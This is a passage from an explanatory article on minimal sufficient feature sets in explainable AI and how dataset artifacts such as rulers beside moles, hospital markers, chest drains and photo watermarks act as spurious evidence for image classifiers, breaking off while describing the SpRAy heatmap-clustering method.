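# Spurious certificates: dataset artifacts as a model's minimal sufficient evidence

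## What a minimal sufficient set of features is, and when it is spurious

A classifier is a program that assigns a label to an input, such as "malignant" or "benign" to a close-up photograph of a mole. Dermatologists tend to lay a ruler beside a mole that already worries them, so a classifier trained on their photographs can learn to treat the ruler as a sign of cancer. Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, describe such a case and suggest exposing it by showing that the ruler's pixels are enough for the classifier to give the same confident answer when everything else is hidden.

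The check was only suggested for that cancer classifier. Winkler, Sies and colleagues (2021), in *Association between different scale bars in dermoscopic images and diagnostic performance*, ran a similar test by adding scale bars instead of hiding moles. They took images of 130 lesions (107 harmless moles and 23 melanomas), added scale bars of six designs, and ran the images through a commercial melanoma network with market approval. Without the bars, the network correctly classified 87.9% of the harmless moles. Four of the six designs lowered that figure to between 0% and 43.9%. At 0%, the network called all 107 harmless moles malignant, so adding that bar was sufficient for a malignant classification of any harmless mole in the set.

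In explainable AI, a *sufficient set* is a set of input features (pixels, words, columns of a table) whose values keep the model's prediction the same when someone masks or varies the rest of the input. A *certificate* is a minimal sufficient set, meaning that it no longer suffices if any feature is removed. The literature has several names for nearly the same object, including sufficient input subset, anchor, sufficient reason, abductive explanation, prime implicant and minimal sufficient pixel set. Much of the difference between them is in what each method substitutes for the missing features.

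### Keeping the label and keeping the confidence

Let f be the model, x the input and S a subset of the features of x. Write x_S for the values of x on S, and (x_S; z) for an input that has those values on S and takes the rest from some z. *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* (Bassan, Eliav and Gur, 2025) gives the simplest definition, in which S is sufficient if the same class scores highest for (x_S; z) as for x. *What made you do this?* (Carter, Mueller and colleagues, 2018) instead puts the condition on confidence, requiring f(x_S) ≥ τ, where f is here the probability that the model gives to the predicted class and τ is a threshold fixed in advance.

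The same features can meet one condition and fall far short of the other. In *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*, Kelly and Chockler (2025) show a photograph that ResNet50, a standard image network, labels "washbasin" with confidence 0.6. When they mask all but a very small part of the photograph, the label is still "washbasin", but the confidence is only 0.04. That is enough to be the highest score because the remaining confidence is spread over a great many classes. The small part is therefore sufficient if the condition is keeping the label, but far from sufficient if the condition is a confidence of 0.99. A statement that some artifact "suffices" means little unless the reader knows which condition its author used.

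If the model already gives the label to an input with everything masked, the empty set is sufficient, and Kelly and Chockler accept it as the explanation. Carter and colleagues' 2018 method returns nothing in this case, since they reason that the label is a sort of default and no particular part of x accounts for it. This often happens with medical images, where "healthy" is a natural default. In *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026), Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues compute minimal sufficient pixel sets for brain scans and skin lesions. They find these sets less informative when the classifier reports no tumour, because masking helps to locate a tumour and there is none to locate. For those images, they look for a small change that would flip the answer to "diseased".

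### What replaces the missing features

A *fill-in rule* determines what replaces the features outside S. Four rules are common, and whether S is sufficient can depend on which one is used.

The rule that needs the least computation is to give each missing feature a preset value, called a fixed baseline. For sufficient input subsets, Carter and colleagues replace each missing feature with its average over the data, reasoning that the average input should lead to no noteworthy decision. They found that zeros, a popular alternative, disturbed predictions more than averages did, while random values drawn separately for each feature had roughly the same effect as averages. They kept the averages, which need only one query per set and always give the same answer.

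However, one baseline tests a set of features against only one background, and an example from Kelly and Chockler shows how little that can guarantee. ResNet50 labels a photograph "ladybug", and it gives the same label to a small set of the photograph's pixels on a blank field. Restoring at most twenty more pixels from the photograph changes the label to "eft", a young newt, and restoring all of them changes it back to "ladybug". In a *monotonic* model, adding true pixels to a sufficient set would never change the label, but image classifiers do not have to be monotonic.

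Random draws test a set against many backgrounds. Anchors, a method that Ribeiro and colleagues published in 2018, holds the features in S fixed, perturbs the others at random again and again, and accepts S if the label survives in a large enough share of the samples. That share is the precision target. In symbols, the probability over z that (x_S; z) keeps the label of x must be at least 1 − δ, for some small δ. The weak point is where the samples come from. Wang, Khosravi and Van den Broeck (2021), in *Probabilistic Sufficient Explanations*, observe that perturbations around one input can be improbable or outright impossible as data, and that nobody may care how the model classifies them.

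Wang and colleagues draw the missing features from a model of the data, conditional on the features in S. If S contains a word such as "not", the rest of the sentence should then be the kind of sentence in which "not" occurs. A set can be scored by its *same-decision probability*, the share of realistic completions that keep the label, or by its *expected prediction*, the model's average output over those completions. Wang and colleagues search for the set of at most k features with the highest expected prediction, partly because the same-decision probability is very hard to compute and partly because it counts a barely favored label the same as a near-certain one. The expected prediction also gives a lower bound on the same-decision probability. Suppose the model answers "malignant" whenever its output is 0.5 or more, and its average output over completions is 0.9. Completions that keep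 the label have outputs of at most 1, and the others have outputs below 0.5, so more than 80% must keep the label. In general, the same-decision probability is at least (EP − T)/(U − T), where EP is the expected prediction, T is the decision threshold and U is the highest output the model can give once S is fixed.

The strictest rule lets the features outside S take any possible value. S is an *abductive explanation* of the label if every input that agrees with x on S gets that label, and no smaller part of S has this property. Logicians call this a prime implicant. *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (Marques-Silva, 2022) gives a formula over three yes/no variables that is true whenever the first two are true. Fixing only the first as true is not sufficient, because the formula is false when the second is false. "Sufficient reason" is another name for an abductive explanation,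 although Bassan and colleagues use it for a sufficient set under any fill-in rule.

This guarantee usually requires adding many features to the set to rule out every exception, as Wang and colleagues point out, and a certificate that includes most of the image is of little use. A compromise, which Bassan and colleagues call "robust", admits only values within a small distance of the original input. Kelly and Chockler consider the logical methods unsuitable for image classifiers, because these methods can compute explanations efficiently only for models with special properties such as monotonicity. Marques-Silva is more optimistic about hard computations in general, and cites two decades of solvers that handle large problems classed as intractable in theory.

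If the baseline is itself a possible input, any set that suffices under every possible value also suffices under the three other rules, but the reverse is not guaranteed. The difference between the strictest rule and the grey baseline is large for the ruler. It suffices against grey if the network classifies a ruler on a grey field as malignant, but to suffice under every possible value, it would have to produce that diagnosis alongside any mole, however harmless. The worst scale bar in the experiment by Winkler and colleagues falls in between, with 107 real moles as the background. That result is also more believable in one respect, because a network might actually receive a photograph of a mole with a ruler. According to *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong* (2025), virtually every image that its masking tool produces is unlike the networks' training data, and the mask itself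 may affect how a network classifies such an image.

### Minimal, smallest and necessary

An invented classifier uses three yes/no features: a ruler in the photograph, an irregular border and uneven colour. It labels a photograph "malignant" if there is a ruler, or if the border is irregular and the colour uneven. For a photograph with all three features, the ruler alone is a certificate. The border and colour together are also a certificate, though neither is enough alone. Both sets are *subset-minimal*, meaning that no proper part of either suffices, but only the ruler is a *smallest* sufficient set.

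Most methods look for the smallest set they can find, on the common assumption that people understand short explanations better. The result is rarely known to be the smallest possible. Bassan and colleagues prove that finding a smallest sufficient set for a common type of neural network is NP-complete even with a fixed baseline, and that guaranteeing a set anywhere near the smallest size is also hard. Practical search methods produce approximately minimal sets. The word "minimal" also needs care for models that behave like the one in the ladybug example, because dropping any single feature may break sufficiency while dropping several at once restores it. The search procedure that Carter and colleagues devised in 2018 guarantees only that no single feature is superfluous.

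A *necessary feature* is one that belongs to every certificate for a given prediction. The invented classifier has none for this photograph. If the ruler is covered, the classifier still answers "malignant", because the border and colour are sufficient together. An inspector who tested for reliance on rulers by removing them would conclude that this classifier doesn't rely on them, although it labels any mole beside a ruler "malignant". If the mole had a smooth edge, the ruler would be necessary, because it would be the only certificate left.

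Kelly and Chockler use "necessary" in a different sense. For them, a set of pixels is necessary if masking it, with the rest of the image intact, changes the label. If a feature belongs to every certificate, the remaining features cannot be sufficient, since they could otherwise be reduced to a certificate without it. Under a fixed baseline, masking that feature alone must therefore change the label. The converse holds when the fill-in rule admits every possible value, so a feature that can change the label by itself must then be in every certificate. With a fixed baseline the converse can fail, because masking one pixel of the whole image may change the label even though a small patch elsewhere, on a blank field, would have been sufficient without that pixel. Kelly and Chockler also define *complete* sets, which are both sufficient and necessary in their sense and are usually larger. For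 the washbasin, the complete set gets a confidence of about 0.76, higher than the whole photograph, and the photograph without it is labeled "toilet seat".

### When a certificate is spurious

The definition so far does not distinguish a certificate consisting of a ruler from one consisting of a melanoma. A certificate can be exactly the tissue that a pathologist would point to, which is a good sign about the model.

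An *artifact* is a trace of how people collected the data that predicts the label but has no bearing on the task. A *shortcut* is a decision rule that relies on an artifact and fails where the artifact is absent or means something else. *Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models* gives an example of both from the public image archive of the International Skin Imaging Collaboration. Some of the archive's pictures contain coloured patches, and all of these show benign lesions. A standard classifier trained on the archive learned to use the patches. When the researchers inserted a patch next to a malignant lesion, the classifier's answer could change to benign, which is a far more dangerous error than the false alarms caused by the ruler.

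Not every misleading cue is an artifact. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey, uses the example of telling waterbirds from landbirds. If only the waterbird pictures carry a photographer's signature, the signature is an artifact, because the correlation comes from the sampling. A lake behind the bird is not an artifact, because waterbirds do spend more time on water, and even a perfect sample of the world's birds would show the correlation. The survey counts both correlations as spurious, since the intended task is to judge by the bird, and its definition of a shortcut covers reliance on either.

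A *spurious certificate* is a certificate made up of artifact features. This means that the set of features suffices for this model, predicts the label in this dataset, and has no bearing on the task. Anyone who can query the model can check the first condition under a stated fill-in rule, and anyone with the labelled data can check the second by counting. The scale-bar experiment tests only the first condition. It shows how the bars affect the network's answers, but not whether bars were associated with melanomas in the more than 150,000 images from which the network learned.

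The third condition needs a domain expert and is hard to judge even for the ruler. Whether a feature is spurious depends on the task, and querying the model can't settle which task its users meant. The ruler records that a doctor was worried, doctors are often right to worry, and in the clinic that supplied the photographs a ruler would presumably go on predicting cancer. But if the classifier is supposed to judge the mole, for a patient whom no doctor has examined yet, it should not use a doctor's earlier suspicion. Similarly, in the survey's bird example, the lake would be the relevant feature and the plumage the spurious one for someone who wanted to classify by habitat.

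Kelly and colleagues therefore separate auditing a classifier from judging clinical plausibility. A change that resembles no disease may still turn "healthy" into "diseased", and they consider finding such mismatches the purpose of an audit. A clinician has to recognise the mismatch, though, which is much easier when the certificate shows a ruler than when it consists of forty scattered pixels. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, Carter and colleagues found that certificates at 99% confidence covered on average less than 5% of the image and looked like nonsense to people. Kelly and Chockler caution that models can use real properties of an object that people cannot make out, so a set that looks meaningless may or may not be relevant to the task.

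### Certificates and feature attributions

The more familiar kind of explanation is a *feature attribution*, which gives every input feature an importance score, often shown as a heatmap. LIME and SHAP are the best-known methods. A heatmap that highlights the ruler shows that the ruler contributed and roughly how much compared with the mole, which a certificate does not. But it doesn't show whether the ruler alone would have been enough. Scores for single features also handle combinations poorly. Wang and colleagues mention pairs of features that cancel each other out, and Bassan, Gur and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Explaining Neural Networks for Business Process Monitoring*, object that additive scores assume the model is close to linear around the input, which modern networks often are not. A certificate makes a narrower claim that someone else can check by running the model again, but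 it gives no information about anything outside the set, including other evidence that would have been just as sufficient. Some tools combine the two approaches by ranking pixels by importance and then extracting a certificate from the ranking.

### A claim about the model and a claim about the dataset

People use certificates to support two different conclusions. One is that these features alone are enough for this model to give this label. The other is that such features carry enough signal in the dataset for a model to do well without learning the task. The ruler example suggests both conclusions, so it is easy to confuse them.

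Testing the claim about the model means masking the rest of the input and querying that same model. Testing the claim about the dataset means training new models on only the kept features and measuring their accuracy on new examples reduced in the same way. Carter and colleagues ran both tests on CIFAR-10, and the results show why the first cannot replace the second. They kept the 5% of pixels in each test image that best supported one network's prediction. That network classified the reduced images with 94.8% accuracy. A second network of the same design, trained on the same data from a different random start, reached 25.8% on them, and networks of two other designs reached 29.2% and 27.5%, where guessing would give 10%.

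Yet when Carter and colleagues trained new networks on reduced training images, those networks lost little accuracy on reduced test images. The researchers conclude that the sparse pixels carry statistical signals that belong to the benchmark itself. But a previously trained network had chosen which pixels to keep in each image by how well they supported its own predicted class, so this choice may have given the new networks some of what the first had learned.

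The two claims also call for different repairs. In the skin-image archive, the researchers painted over the coloured patches in the training pictures, and the classifier they then trained relied on patches less. Editing the data does not change a classifier already in use. Finding a patch in the data also does not show that a particular classifier relies on it, since the classifier may have learned to ignore it. Testing for reliance requires showing the classifier a patch and checking its answer.

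## Hospital markers and other artifacts in medical images

Technicians place a metal token in the frame of a chest X-ray to mark the patient's left or right side, software may stamp text in a corner, and every type of scanner has its own contrast and sharpness. These details aren't signs of pneumonia, but they can reveal which hospital took the picture, and some hospitals see far more pneumonia than others.

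Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, tested pneumonia-detection networks across three American hospital systems. They used 158,323 X-rays: 112,120 from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, 42,396 from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and 3,807 from Indiana University's network. Pneumonia was labeled in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images, compared with 1.2% at the NIH and 1.0% in Indiana. Most of Mount Sinai's images were portable scans of inpatients too unstable to go to the radiology department, while all of Indiana's patients were outpatients. Labeling may also explain part of the gap, because the software that processed Mount Sinai's reports counted a case as positive even if the radiologist mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility.

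### Ranking patients by hospital

Zech and colleagues measured performance by AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUC is the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen patient with the disease above a randomly chosen patient without it, counting ties as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

A rule that ignored the images and ranked every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient reached an AUC of 0.861 on the two hospitals' combined test images. Mount Sinai supplied 91% of the two hospitals' pneumonia images, and the NIH supplied 80% of the images without pneumonia. For a rule with only two ranks, the AUC is the average of those two shares, or about 0.86. So the hospital was highly predictive of the label, whether or not a network used it.

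A network trained on images from Mount Sinai and the NIH reached an AUC of 0.931 on new images from the same two hospitals and 0.815 on images from Indiana. The 0.931 is misleading because, in the combined test set, most comparisons between a patient with pneumonia and one without are also comparisons between Mount Sinai and the NIH. A network that recognises the hospital can get those right with little ability to detect pneumonia. The same network scored only 0.805 among Mount Sinai patients and 0.733 among NIH patients, so it did about as well in Indiana as within either hospital where it had trained. The drop from 0.931 to 0.815 therefore doesn't show a loss of skill at an unfamiliar hospital. In Indiana the network also outscored the ones trained on a single hospital (0.725 and 0.756), although Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases, too few to conclude much from the difference.

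### Cohorts that differ only in where the pneumonia is

The three hospitals also differ in their patients' ages, their scanners and their labeling, so these comparisons have other possible explanations. Zech and colleagues therefore built five artificial cohorts, each with 10,000 Mount Sinai patients and 10,000 NIH patients. In every cohort, 5% of patients had pneumonia, and it was equally common in men and women. The cohorts differed only in how the pneumonia cases were divided between the hospitals.

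| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at the NIH | AUC, new images from both hospitals | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

This is the strongest part of the design, because the researchers changed only how they divided the pneumonia cases between the training hospitals and measured the effect. When the division was balanced, the network did equally well on images from those hospitals and from Indiana. The more uneven the division, the better the network did on images from the training hospitals, whichever hospital had more of the cases, so nothing specific to Mount Sinai's patients can explain the improvement. The decline in Indiana is less certain, since the 95% confidence interval for the balanced network (0.645 to 0.819) overlaps the one for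 the worst network (0.552 to 0.730).

The experiment is good evidence that the networks used the hospital's identity when it helped predict the label, but it doesn't establish whether that identity alone was enough to produce an answer of "pneumonia". Testing that would require making a healthy NIH patient's X-ray look like one from Mount Sinai and checking whether the answer changed to "pneumonia".

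### The heatmap of the metal token

The best-known image from this work is a heatmap that highlights the metal token, and people often retell the work as showing that the network diagnosed pneumonia from that token. For example, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, cite it as finding that models can learn to detect pneumonia from differences in the text on X-rays.

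The heatmaps came from a different network, which Zech and colleagues had trained to identify the hospital. It was right for 99.95% of NIH images, 99.98% of Mount Sinai images and 95.6% of Indiana images. For each region in the 7 × 7 grid of its last convolutional layer, the researchers calculated how confidently the network would identify the hospital from that region alone. In a sample of 100 NIH images, an average of 35.7 of the 49 regions were each enough to identify the NIH with at least 95% certainty, and no image had fewer than 21 such regions. The token stands out in the heatmaps of individual patients because the researchers subtracted the average evidence, which left only the most influential regions visible.

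The token was therefore one of many cues sufficient to identify the hospital. It was not necessary, because a network that never saw a token could still have told the hospitals apart. The count of 35.7 is only a rough test of sufficiency, because a region in a late layer draws on a much wider area of the image, and the researchers did not mask the rest of the X-ray. They claimed only that a model could use such features to predict disease indirectly.

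A model can find similar cues within one hospital. Among Mount Sinai's portable scans, another network distinguished those taken on inpatient wards from those taken in the emergency department with 100% accuracy. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%). The wards and the emergency department used scanners from different manufacturers, and the archive stored the emergency department's images with inverted colours and distinctive text. The researchers noticed this only when they looked through the images by hand afterwards.

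### COVID-19 detectors with one source for each label

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many researchers built training sets with all the positive X-rays from one collection and all the negatives from another, so any systematic difference between the collections predicted the label perfectly. DeGrave and colleagues built one the same way, with 408 positive images that a public repository had gathered from journal figures and websites, and 112,120 negative images from the NIH. Their network lost half of its predictive performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain. Simpler models showed the same drop. The drop persisted when the researchers counted a Spanish image as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19 in it, so different label definitions did not explain it. In an article from the University of Washington's Allen School (2021), Janizek added that the known techniques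 for mitigating such associations do not work when the association is perfect.

The researchers used saliency maps, a form of feature attribution, to see which parts of the image mattered. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted left-right markers, arrows, the edges of the image, the diaphragm and the outline of the heart, none of which radiologists routinely use to assess COVID-19.

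DeGrave and colleagues then checked the maps by editing images. They swapped the markers between a positive and a negative X-ray and compared the effect with that of swapping 1,000 random patches of the same size. The positive image's marker raised the negative image's log odds of COVID-19 by 13.85, which multiplies the odds by about a million. The opposite swap divided the positive image's odds by nearly 280. The researchers also moved a negative patient's shoulders to the top corners, because shoulders tended to appear at the upper border in the positive collection and slightly lower in the negative one. This edit multiplied the odds by about 700. Very few random patches had as large an effect.

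These edits show that the network used the markers and the position of the shoulders, at least in the images tested. They come close to a sufficiency test, because moving the marker to another patient's X-ray changed nothing else in the image. But even a millionfold increase in the odds would not change the network's answer if the starting odds were low enough, and a result on one patient's X-ray may not hold on others.

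Removing the visible marks does not solve the problem. Ben Ahmed, Goldgof and colleagues (2021), in *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks*, cropped their X-rays to the lungs to exclude dates, letters and arrows, and trained a network to separate German COVID-19 images from NIH images of other pneumonia. It reached an AUC of 1.00 on new images from those sources and 0.38 on images from elsewhere. An AUC below 0.5 is worse than guessing, so whatever distinguished the two training sources tended to indicate the wrong diagnosis at other hospitals. When both classes came from the Valencia region, the corresponding AUCs were 0.96 and 0.63.

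Part of the explanation may be what Zhang, Griner and colleagues (2023), in *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, call intrinsic shortcuts. They found that the contrast and sharpness of an X-ray, which depend on the equipment and its settings, can act as such shortcuts. A certificate picks out pixels, but contrast affects every pixel, so a certificate might consist entirely of lung tissue and look medically sensible even though the network was responding to the scanner.

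### Scanners and hip fractures

Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019), in *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, used 23,557 hip X-rays from the Mount Sinai system, 3% of them with a fracture. From the images, they could predict the scanner model (AUC 1.00), the scanner's brand (0.98), whether the doctor had marked the order as a priority (0.79), and the fracture itself (0.78). A model given only facts about hospital process, such as the scanner, the department and the order's priority, predicted fractures better (0.89). Adding the image to those facts did not improve the predictions.

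To find out whether the image model depended on patients' circumstances, Badgeley and colleagues kept the 207 test images with fractures and chose comparison images without fractures in four ways. The AUC was 0.77 with random comparison images and 0.76 with patients of similar age and sex. It fell to 0.67 when the patients were also similar in body mass index, pain and recent falls. When the hospital variables were matched as well, it was 0.52, with a confidence interval that included chance (0.5). The image model was sorting patients by their circumstances and could not detect a fracture once those were equal. Some of these circumstances, such as age and a recent fall, are real risk factors rather than artifacts. The researchers did not test whether the scanner's traces alone could make the model answer "fracture".

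Their image model was also weak. It reduced each X-ray to ten numbers, using a network trained on everyday photographs, and the scanner model was the best predictor of eight of them. The ten numbers were unlikely to capture a thin fracture line. The researchers ran the same kind of matched test on an Australian hip-fracture network by Gale and colleagues, and its AUC stayed at 0.99. That network zoomed in on the hip joint, worked at a much higher resolution, and was trained on more fractures. The Australian data contained fewer variables to match on, which makes the test easier to pass, but the result suggests that a network can avoid depending on the scanner even when the scanner is predictive.

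### Ink and rulers beside moles

Skin photographs allow a more direct experiment, because researchers can photograph the same mole with and without the artifact. *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019) tested a melanoma network approved for the European market on 107 harmless moles and 23 melanomas, each photographed with and without gentian violet, a surgical marking ink. Without ink, the network mistook 17 of the harmless moles for melanomas (84.1% specificity). With ink, it mistook 58 (45.8% specificity). When the researchers cropped the marked photographs to focus on the mole, it mistook only three (97.2% specificity). It recognised 95.7% of the melanomas in the unmarked photographs and all of them in the marked and cropped ones.

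The ink was the only thing that changed on the skin, so the network must have used it. But the ink was not sufficient by itself, since the network still classified 49 of the harmless moles correctly with ink beside them. The researchers suspected that melanoma images in the training data contained more ink, but they did not report a count, so we don't know whether ink was predictive there. The network also did better on the cropped images than on images of moles that never had any ink. Either something else around the moles was causing false alarms, or it helped that the mole filled more of the picture.

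In the later scale-bar experiment by Winkler and colleagues, one design was sufficient for a malignant label, because the network called every harmless mole malignant when that bar was in the picture. None of the other artifacts in these medical studies passed a comparable test. A test that checks only whether the label changes does not show whether the network can still rank melanomas above harmless moles, which the AUC measures. Four designs caused many more false alarms, but only two significantly lowered the AUC, to 0.848 and 0.520. With the other designs, the network still mostly ranked melanomas above harmless moles, so a stricter threshold could have removed many of the false alarms. At 0.520 the ranking was close to random, and no threshold would have helped.

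### Chest drains and testing at another hospital

A pneumothorax is air trapped between the lung and the chest wall, and doctors often treat it by inserting a tube called a chest drain. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026) reports that Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found that a network trained on NIH X-rays had an AUC of 0.940 on images with drains and 0.770 on images without them. It also reports that Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues found the same pattern in CheXpert, another large collection. Such a network is more likely to miss patients who have not been treated yet, and they are the ones who most need the diagnosis.

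Severity could explain the same gap if doctors mainly drain large pneumothoraces, which are easier to see. *Clinically focused multi-cohort benchmarking as a tool for external validation* makes that less likely. In its tests, CheXNet, a widely copied chest X-ray network, performed poorly on pneumothoraces of every size when the image showed no tube, and notably better when it showed one. These comparisons support the claim that the networks used drains, although comparing different patients is weaker evidence than editing the same image. They don't show that a drain alone is enough for a network to predict a pneumothorax. Rueckel, Huemmer and colleagues (2021), in *Pneumothorax detection in chest radiographs*, tried to reduce the bias by adding annotations within the training images.

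External validation, which tests a model at a hospital that supplied none of its training data, is the usual safeguard against shortcuts, but it works poorly against a network that detects pneumothorax by looking for drains. Doctors everywhere treat pneumothorax with drains, so such a network may do well at every hospital. Zech and colleagues warned in 2018 that models of this kind might generalise well and still be of little clinical use.

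DeGrave and colleagues made the same point about COVID-19. In both of their datasets, networks could recognise a patient's sex and whether the X-rays had passed through the body from front to back or the reverse, and the difference in patients' positions also appeared in both. Some of the performance that remained on the data from Spain could therefore rest on these cues, and the researchers concluded that only a minority of the original performance came from signs of the disease. Ben Ahmed and colleagues suspected something similar when a network trained on Spanish COVID-19 images classified 88% of a set of images from Arkansas correctly, compared with only 68% for a network trained on German images. But the first network could also have scored higher because it had learned the disease better, so the comparison is only weak evidence for their suspicion.

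A poor score at another hospital does not prove that a model relied on a shortcut. Harkness, Frangi and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models*, trained ten COVID-19 detectors on images from 25 British hospitals, which avoids taking all the images for each label from a single source. The models were about as accurate as radiologists on British patients but generalised poorly to Spanish ones. However, the Spanish dataset consisted of hand-picked, already cropped images from one type of scanner, and it used a different definition of a positive case. Any of these differences could have lowered the scores.

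External validation tests whether a model will work elsewhere. To test whether it relies on a particular artifact, researchers have to break the link between the artifact and the disease. Badgeley and colleagues did this by matching patients and the skin researchers did it by adding ink, neither of which requires a second hospital.

### Cases from 2025 and 2026

The networks in the older studies are outdated, so their error rates don't show how well current products perform. Zech and colleagues' networks shrank each X-ray to 224 pixels a side, and the COVID-19 detectors of 2020 were a response to a shortage of laboratory tests that ended long ago. But hospitals still stamp their images and insert drains in patients, and researchers who study newer models keep examining the same artifacts.

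One current concern is that developers train a screening model at a large teaching hospital and then send it to clinics with different equipment. *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (2026) describes this risk for models that screen for tuberculosis and pneumonia in poorer regions, where the scanner may stamp a different code on the image or none at all. The researchers look for the network components that carry the shortcut, to learn whether removing them would help or only make the model worse. *Look What the Probes Dragged In!* studies the drain problem in MedCLIP, a model that learned from medical images and text. Drains are already in the data, unlike hospital tags that experimenters add themselves, and nobody knows beforehand how heavily a model relies on them.

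General-purpose models use similar shortcuts. *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (2026) prompted a model to separate normal from abnormal chest X-rays and ranked the visual concepts behind its answers. One of the top concepts was "wiring", which responded to pacemaker wires and the leads of heart monitors. Like the ruler beside a mole, these wires are there because a doctor was already worried. The ranking is evidence that the model used wires, but not that wires alone were enough to make it answer "abnormal".

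Some newer work concerns cues that are harder to call artifacts. *RoentMod* (2025) describes a tool that edits real chest X-rays while preserving the patient's anatomy. Its results suggest that models trained to report many diseases at once may treat one disease as a sign of another because the two often occur together in the training data. The cue is then a genuine medical finding, but for a different diagnosis. Other cues are invisible to people, and *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) argues for methods that can locate these too. It lists age, sex and race among the attributes that can act as unintended predictors in chest X-rays, mammograms and brain scans.

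None of these studies of markers, scanners, ink or drains searched for a certificate, but in 2026 Kelly and colleagues computed certificates for brain scans and skin lesions to build counterfactual images. Their method takes pixel values from the certificate of a diseased image and moves part of a healthy image towards those values until the classifier's prediction changes. A user can confine the change to a chosen region, so an auditor could apply the method to the corner of an X-ray that contains the metal token.

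## Source tags and watermarks in photographs

Photographs from the web often carry a mark of their source, such as a copyright line in a corner or a company's name across the middle. If most pictures of one kind of object come from one website, that site's mark can predict the object. *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) describes this happening in PASCAL VOC, a standard dataset for testing image classifiers. The dataset's creators gathered the images automatically from the photo-sharing site Flickr, where horse photographs very often had a copyright watermark.

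In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) found this source tag at the bottom or bottom left of about a fifth of the horse images. The 2007 edition of the collection, which has 9,963 images in 20 classes, had been a benchmark for years before anyone noticed the tag. Clever Hans was a horse in Berlin that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its examiner's body language.

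### The horse detector

Lapuschkin and colleagues compared two classifiers. One was a Fisher-vector classifier, an older design that summarises small local patterns across the whole image and within seven sub-areas of it, then passes the summary to a separate yes/no detector for each class. The other was a neural network first trained on the 1,000 categories of ImageNet, a much larger photograph collection, and then adapted to PASCAL VOC. Their scores for finding horses gave no sign that they worked differently, with an average precision of 80.5% for the Fisher-vector classifier and 81.6% for the network.

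The difference appeared in heatmaps made by layer-wise relevance propagation, a feature attribution method that works backwards through a classifier and divides its output among the pixels. For a tagged photograph, the network's heatmap highlighted the horse and rider, while the Fisher-vector heatmap highlighted the tag. When the researchers edited out the tag, the Fisher-vector classifier no longer detected a horse, but the network's output hardly changed. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car in a green meadow, the Fisher-vector classifier's answer changed from "car" to "horse".

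They showed these edits on example images and did not count how often the edits worked. They also compared tagged and untagged horse photographs across the test set. The Fisher-vector classifier recognized a considerably larger share of the tagged ones, while the network's success rate was about the same for both.

Lapuschkin and colleagues think the network didn't rely on the tag because it had already learned what horses look like from ImageNet categories such as "sorrel" and "zebra". The Fisher-vector classifier learned only from the small PASCAL VOC collection, and because it divided each image into sub-areas, it could easily learn what tends to appear in a corner. However, *How Much Can I Trust You?* (2020) reports that a neural network called VGG16, trained on the 2007 images, did give the tag high relevance.

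### What insertion and removal each show

Pasting the tag onto a picture of something else tests whether the tag is sufficient for the answer "horse", and cutting it out of a horse picture tests whether it is necessary. Both results are easy to overinterpret when four-fifths of the horse pictures have no tag.

One successful insertion shows only that the tag was enough in that picture. The meadow behind the sports car may already have counted as weak evidence for a horse, and the same tag might have failed on a car in a garage. To show that the tag is generally sufficient, a researcher would need to measure the share of pictures whose label changes to "horse" when the tag is added, like the counts in the scale-bar experiment on moles. Any picture can receive a tag, so the test can be repeated on every background in the dataset.

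Removing the tag can test only pictures that have one. If the classifier's answer changes, the rest of the picture was not enough to preserve the original answer, so under the strictest fill-in rule every certificate for that picture must include at least part of the tag. In untagged pictures, the classifier has to use something else. A tag can therefore be necessary for one prediction even though the classifier recognises most horses without it.

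If removing the tag doesn't change the answer, the classifier may still rely on it, as the invented mole classifier relied on rulers. Many of the untagged horses in PASCAL VOC were jumping hurdles at horse shows, and the Fisher-vector classifier also used the hurdles. A picture with both clues might therefore still be classified as "horse" without the tag.

A removal test averaged over a whole dataset can also make a rare artifact look harmless. Hinns and Martens (2024), in *Exposing Image Classifier Shortcuts with Counterfactual Frequency (CoF) Tables*, trained a classifier to separate horses from zebras after adding watermarks to 10% of the horse images. Removing the watermark changed the classifier's answer in 24.5% of the images where their software detected one, but in only 1.2% of all images, because only about 5% of the images had a watermark. Blurring trees changed the answer in 5.3%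 of all images, largely because trees are common. An auditor who ranked features by the share of all images affected would have put the watermark last among the seven that exceeded 1%.

### Finding the tag without looking for it

Both tests require someone to suspect the tag first, and nobody can inspect thousands of heatmaps closely. Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore developed Spectral Relevance Analysis, or SpRAy, which sorts heatmaps into groups. It works as follows:

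1. Compute a heatmap for every image of a class.
2. Shrink the heatmaps to the same small size, such as 20 × 20.
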